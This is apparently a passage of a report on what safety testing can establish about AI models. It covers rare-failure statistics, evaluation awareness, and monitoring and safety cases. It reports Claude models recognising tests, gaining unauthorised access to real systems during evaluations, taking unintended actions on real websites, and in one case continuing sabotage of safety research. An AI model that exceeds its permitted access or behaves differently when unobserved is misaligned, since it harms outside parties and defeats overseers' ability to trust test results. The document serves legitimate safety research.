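Even within triage, average accuracy depends heavily on how urgent users' cases are. On cases with one clearly correct level of urgency, ChatGPT Health was right for 35% of non-urgent cases, 93% of semi-urgent ones, 77% of urgent ones and 48% of emergencies. If its users' cases were split 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% across those four levels, its accuracy would be 51%. If the split were 10%, 60%, 25% and 5%, it would be 81%. With the first split, missing every emergency would lower the average by only about half a percentage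 point.

Test designers choose the mix of emergency and non-emergency cases, and that mix affects how impressive a score is. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, but half of its cases were emergencies, so always recommending the emergency department would have scored 50%. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* explicitly compares models with a rule that escalates every patient. On its 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest safety score, though four other models scored too close to it to tell apart, and the lowest-scoring model did worse than the rule.

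One response is to test many uses separately. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses into five categories, including decision support, writing clinical notes and communicating with patients. Separate tests show where a model is weak, but someone still has to decide how much each category counts.

A developer could instead sample real conversations, which would show what people ask but rarely what was wrong with them, because most users don't come back to report a diagnosis. Penda is in a better position because it knows which patients its clinicians see, can ask physicians to review a sample of visits, and can repeat the review whenever it changes the model.

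## What can safety tests establish about a frontier model that may recognise them?

Penda can estimate how often its clinicians make mistakes by reviewing a sample of visits, because mistakes are fairly common. Safety tests of frontier models look for behaviour that should be extremely rare, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon or sabotaging a user's work, so a sample may be too small to include any. A capable model may also recognise the test, which makes a clean result harder to interpret.

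### How many tests a rare failure requires

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 test queries without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which would allow up to three million failures in a billion uses. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a billion uses at that rate would still produce about a thousand failures.

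If the person or program judging the answers notices only half the failures, the tester needs six million clean results instead of three million.

Engineers who certify aircraft software have faced this problem for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

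In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by running the software and waiting for it to fail. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to the first failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

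Repairing faults as they appear makes software more reliable, but it doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later ones take more testing to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. Repairing a program or retraining a language model can also introduce a new fault, in which case the earlier clean record is no longer a good guide.

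Faster computers have since allowed many more simulated tests. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging results are trustworthy. They also argue that how much testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, so no single numerical limit applies to all software.

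### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test query by estimating how likely it is to produce a bad answer, instead of recording only whether it did so once. A language model's answers to the same request vary, so it might refuse thousands of times and then comply. Much of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to produce a bad answer. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of queries grows fairly regularly as the number of queries increases.

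For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. The developer could make this forecast even if none of the first 1,000 queries had produced a harmful answer.

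In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across the main misuse experiments, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

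The experiments covered increases of up to a thousandfold, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond them. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has a similar limitation because it checks its forecasts by dividing one collection of 309 questions, each in 25 wordings, into one set for estimation and another that stands in for real use.

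### How recognition limits what a test can show

Recognition matters because it could let a model behave differently in tests and in use. To see how large the difference could be, keep P for tests and Q for use, and let b(x) be the probability that the model behaves badly in situation x. The rate of bad behaviour is B_P = Σ P(x) b(x) in tests and B_Q = Σ Q(x) b(x) in use, so

B_Q − B_P = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] b(x)

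Since b(x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when the model always behaves badly in situations that are more common in use than in tests, and never behaves badly in the others. Therefore

B_Q ≤ B_P + TV(P, Q)

The total variation distance, TV, is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the situations that are more common in use than in testing. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no situations in common.

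TV also measures how well anyone could tell tests from use. If a situation is equally likely to come from either, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. The table shows what this implies if the rate of bad behaviour in tests is exactly zero.

| Accuracy of the best possible guesser | TV | Highest possible rate of bad behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2% |
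| 75% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

If a model can recognise tests perfectly, a clean result by itself puts no bound on its failure rate in use. Even slight recognisability undermines strong safety claims. For a clean result to guarantee a failure rate below one in a million, the best possible guesser could tell tests from use with at most 50.00005% accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring even one guesser's accuracy that precisely would take about seven trillion cases. A better guesser might exist, so a failed attempt to tell tests from use doesn't prove that they are indistinguishable.

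The bound describes what the test results can't rule out, which may still be unlikely. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its written principles for its Claude models, but that doesn't show that training has achieved it.

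The effect of recognition on behaviour is hard to measure. Comparing runs in which the output mentions being tested with runs in which it does not could mislead, because the situations that look most like tests may also be the most extreme. A better experiment would change only what the model believes about being tested, much as Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader.

### How often current models suspect a test

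The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before their release. Its researchers conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that help people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of the models they tested was Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

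The 96% figure is how often the model considered during tests that it might be being tested, not how accurately it can identify them. If it considered this equally often in real use, the thought would not help distinguish tests from real use. If it did so in only 10% of real sessions, the thought alone would distinguish the two well, and TV would be at least 0.86. The figure also doesn't show whether the thought changed the model's behaviour.

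Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring this. As cheema describes, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

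These choices could be harmless, such as pointing out that a scenario looks artificial, or they could include avoiding a bad action the model would otherwise have taken. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the assessment.

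### Teams of agents

Tests can also differ from use in ways unrelated to whether the model recognises them. A safety test might give a task to a single agent, while a company might have many agents working together and reading each other's output.

Suppose an agent working alone takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of tasks, but in 50% of tasks once it has seen a teammate take one. Ten agents working separately on one task each would take an average of 0.10 shortcuts in total. If they worked in sequence and each could see what earlier agents had done, the average would be 0.31. Tests of single agents could measure the 1% rate very precisely without revealing the 50% rate, because they include no teammates. This is another failure of overlap, and it would occur even if the agents never suspected they were being tested.

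### What incidents have revealed about the tests

Agents can affect the outside world during tests. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had done so in a cybersecurity exercise, where its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11% and 35%.

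Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

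Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million, while nine in 43 is about one in five. The two rates are compatible because the first covers a huge variety of situations and the second only one kind of exercise. Of the 481 million, only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer review. A low average can therefore hide a high rate in the few situations where the behaviour is possible.

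In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A model that wrongly believes its actions have no real consequences might do things it would otherwise avoid. Recognising a test could therefore make a model behave worse than it would in use, as well as better. The incidents alone don't show how much the false description contributed to the models' behaviour.

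The problem also occurred outside cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

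Incidents that cause little harm can still be important evidence, because they show what earlier tests and searches missed. In its safety report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations.

### Making tests more like real use

One response to recognition is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models sabotaged safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated frontier AI company. AISI built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source testing framework, to simulate a coding agent working inside such a company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often with this tool than with Petri itself. AISI also checked whether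 models could distinguish the simulated sessions from its own staff's real ones.

In tests of two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI found no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research. It tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests. The tests could still reveal differences between models. Mythos Preview, for instance, continued sabotage at about twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6.

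Including some real situations could help even if the other tests remain obvious. Suppose that a tenth of the test situations come from real use and that nothing distinguishes them from other real situations. Then P(x) is at least Q(x)/10 for every x, so

B_Q ≤ 10 × B_P

A rate below one in ten million in these tests would then guarantee a rate below one in a million in use. The guarantee holds only if the real situations represent all the ways people will use the model, which one organisation's coding sessions would not. A model that mentions testing less often may still be able to recognise a test.

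Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers would have it, but this also allowed the agents to affect people outside the exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes made afterwards, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of tests.

### Looking inside the model and releasing it in stages

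Inspecting a model's internal states can reveal that it has detected signs of a test even when its outputs don't mention them. But someone has to interpret those states, and the methods may miss one nobody thought to look for. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar weakness in explanations of image models, which were much less useful to people who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts.

Developers can also limit who uses a model at first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Restricting access reduces the possible harm from misuse, and early use gives developers real cases to learn from.

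How quickly should a developer expand access if nothing goes wrong? Suppose that before release, every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n uses without a failure, the probability that the next m uses will also be free of failures is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean uses, the chance that the next 100,000 are also clean is about 91%. It falls to 50% for the next million and 9% for the next ten million. A different starting assumption would change these numbers, and further evidence that the model is safe would raise them. But a clean record supports a small expansion in use much better than a large one.

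The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones and that someone notices every failure. Organisations that pass a security check may use a model differently from the general public, so a clean record with them may not carry over to public use.

### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring can find failures that tests missed and stop some of them before they cause harm. It also provides evidence from real use, although a model may behave differently if it knows about the monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring methods are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says monitoring typically uses one frontier model to review another's actions and written reasoning.

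The reviewing model can make mistakes too, so a developer needs evidence that the monitoring works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test the companies' claims about their monitoring. For example, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent operating without permission. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI. Outside evaluators would have more access than they do now, but they would still need the developer's permission.

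### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so developers should state exactly what they claim about their system.

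Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this structure. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undiscovered severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. The report supports the latter claim with Anthropic's experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones and its alignment tests. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

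Setting out the argument this way lets critics see which claims depend on which evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence independent. Suppose that harm would occur only if three safeguards all failed, and that each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared problem defeats all three, the chance that all three fail is at least 5%. Evaluation awareness could be such a problem if developers checked several safeguards with tests that the model recognised. The developer also usually writes the safety case and has a commercial interest in its conclusion.

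### Why low failure rates are still evidence

No realistic safety test is completely indistinguishable from use, but good results can still greatly reduce the estimated risk if we think models that behave badly only when they aren't being tested are fairly unlikely to begin with. The total variation bound can make testing seem pointless because it doesn't account for how likely such models are.

Suppose that before testing we give a model an 88% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of behaving badly in 1% of all situations, including tests, and a 2% chance of behaving badly only outside tests. A model of the second kind would have about a one in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. If the model passes them all, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 12% to about 2.2%. Almost all the remaining risk is that the model behaves badly only outside tests, so further tests of the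 same kind would hardly reduce it.

Real use can provide evidence about that possibility. Suppose such a model would behave badly once in 10,000 ordinary uses, and the developer reviews 100,000 uses and finds no problem. If reviewers notice every failure, the result nearly rules the possibility out. If they notice only one failure in ten, the probability that the model is of this kind falls from about 2.2% to 0.8%.

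Wide use of earlier models is relevant for the same reason. If frontier models often caused serious harm in ordinary conversations, we would expect to see many cases among the billions of queries they process each day. This evidence is weaker for a new model with new abilities, and for harm that is hard to notice. It is weakest for situations that have not yet arisen, such as giving a model unsupervised control of a company's safety research, because ordinary conversations include no examples of what a model does in them.
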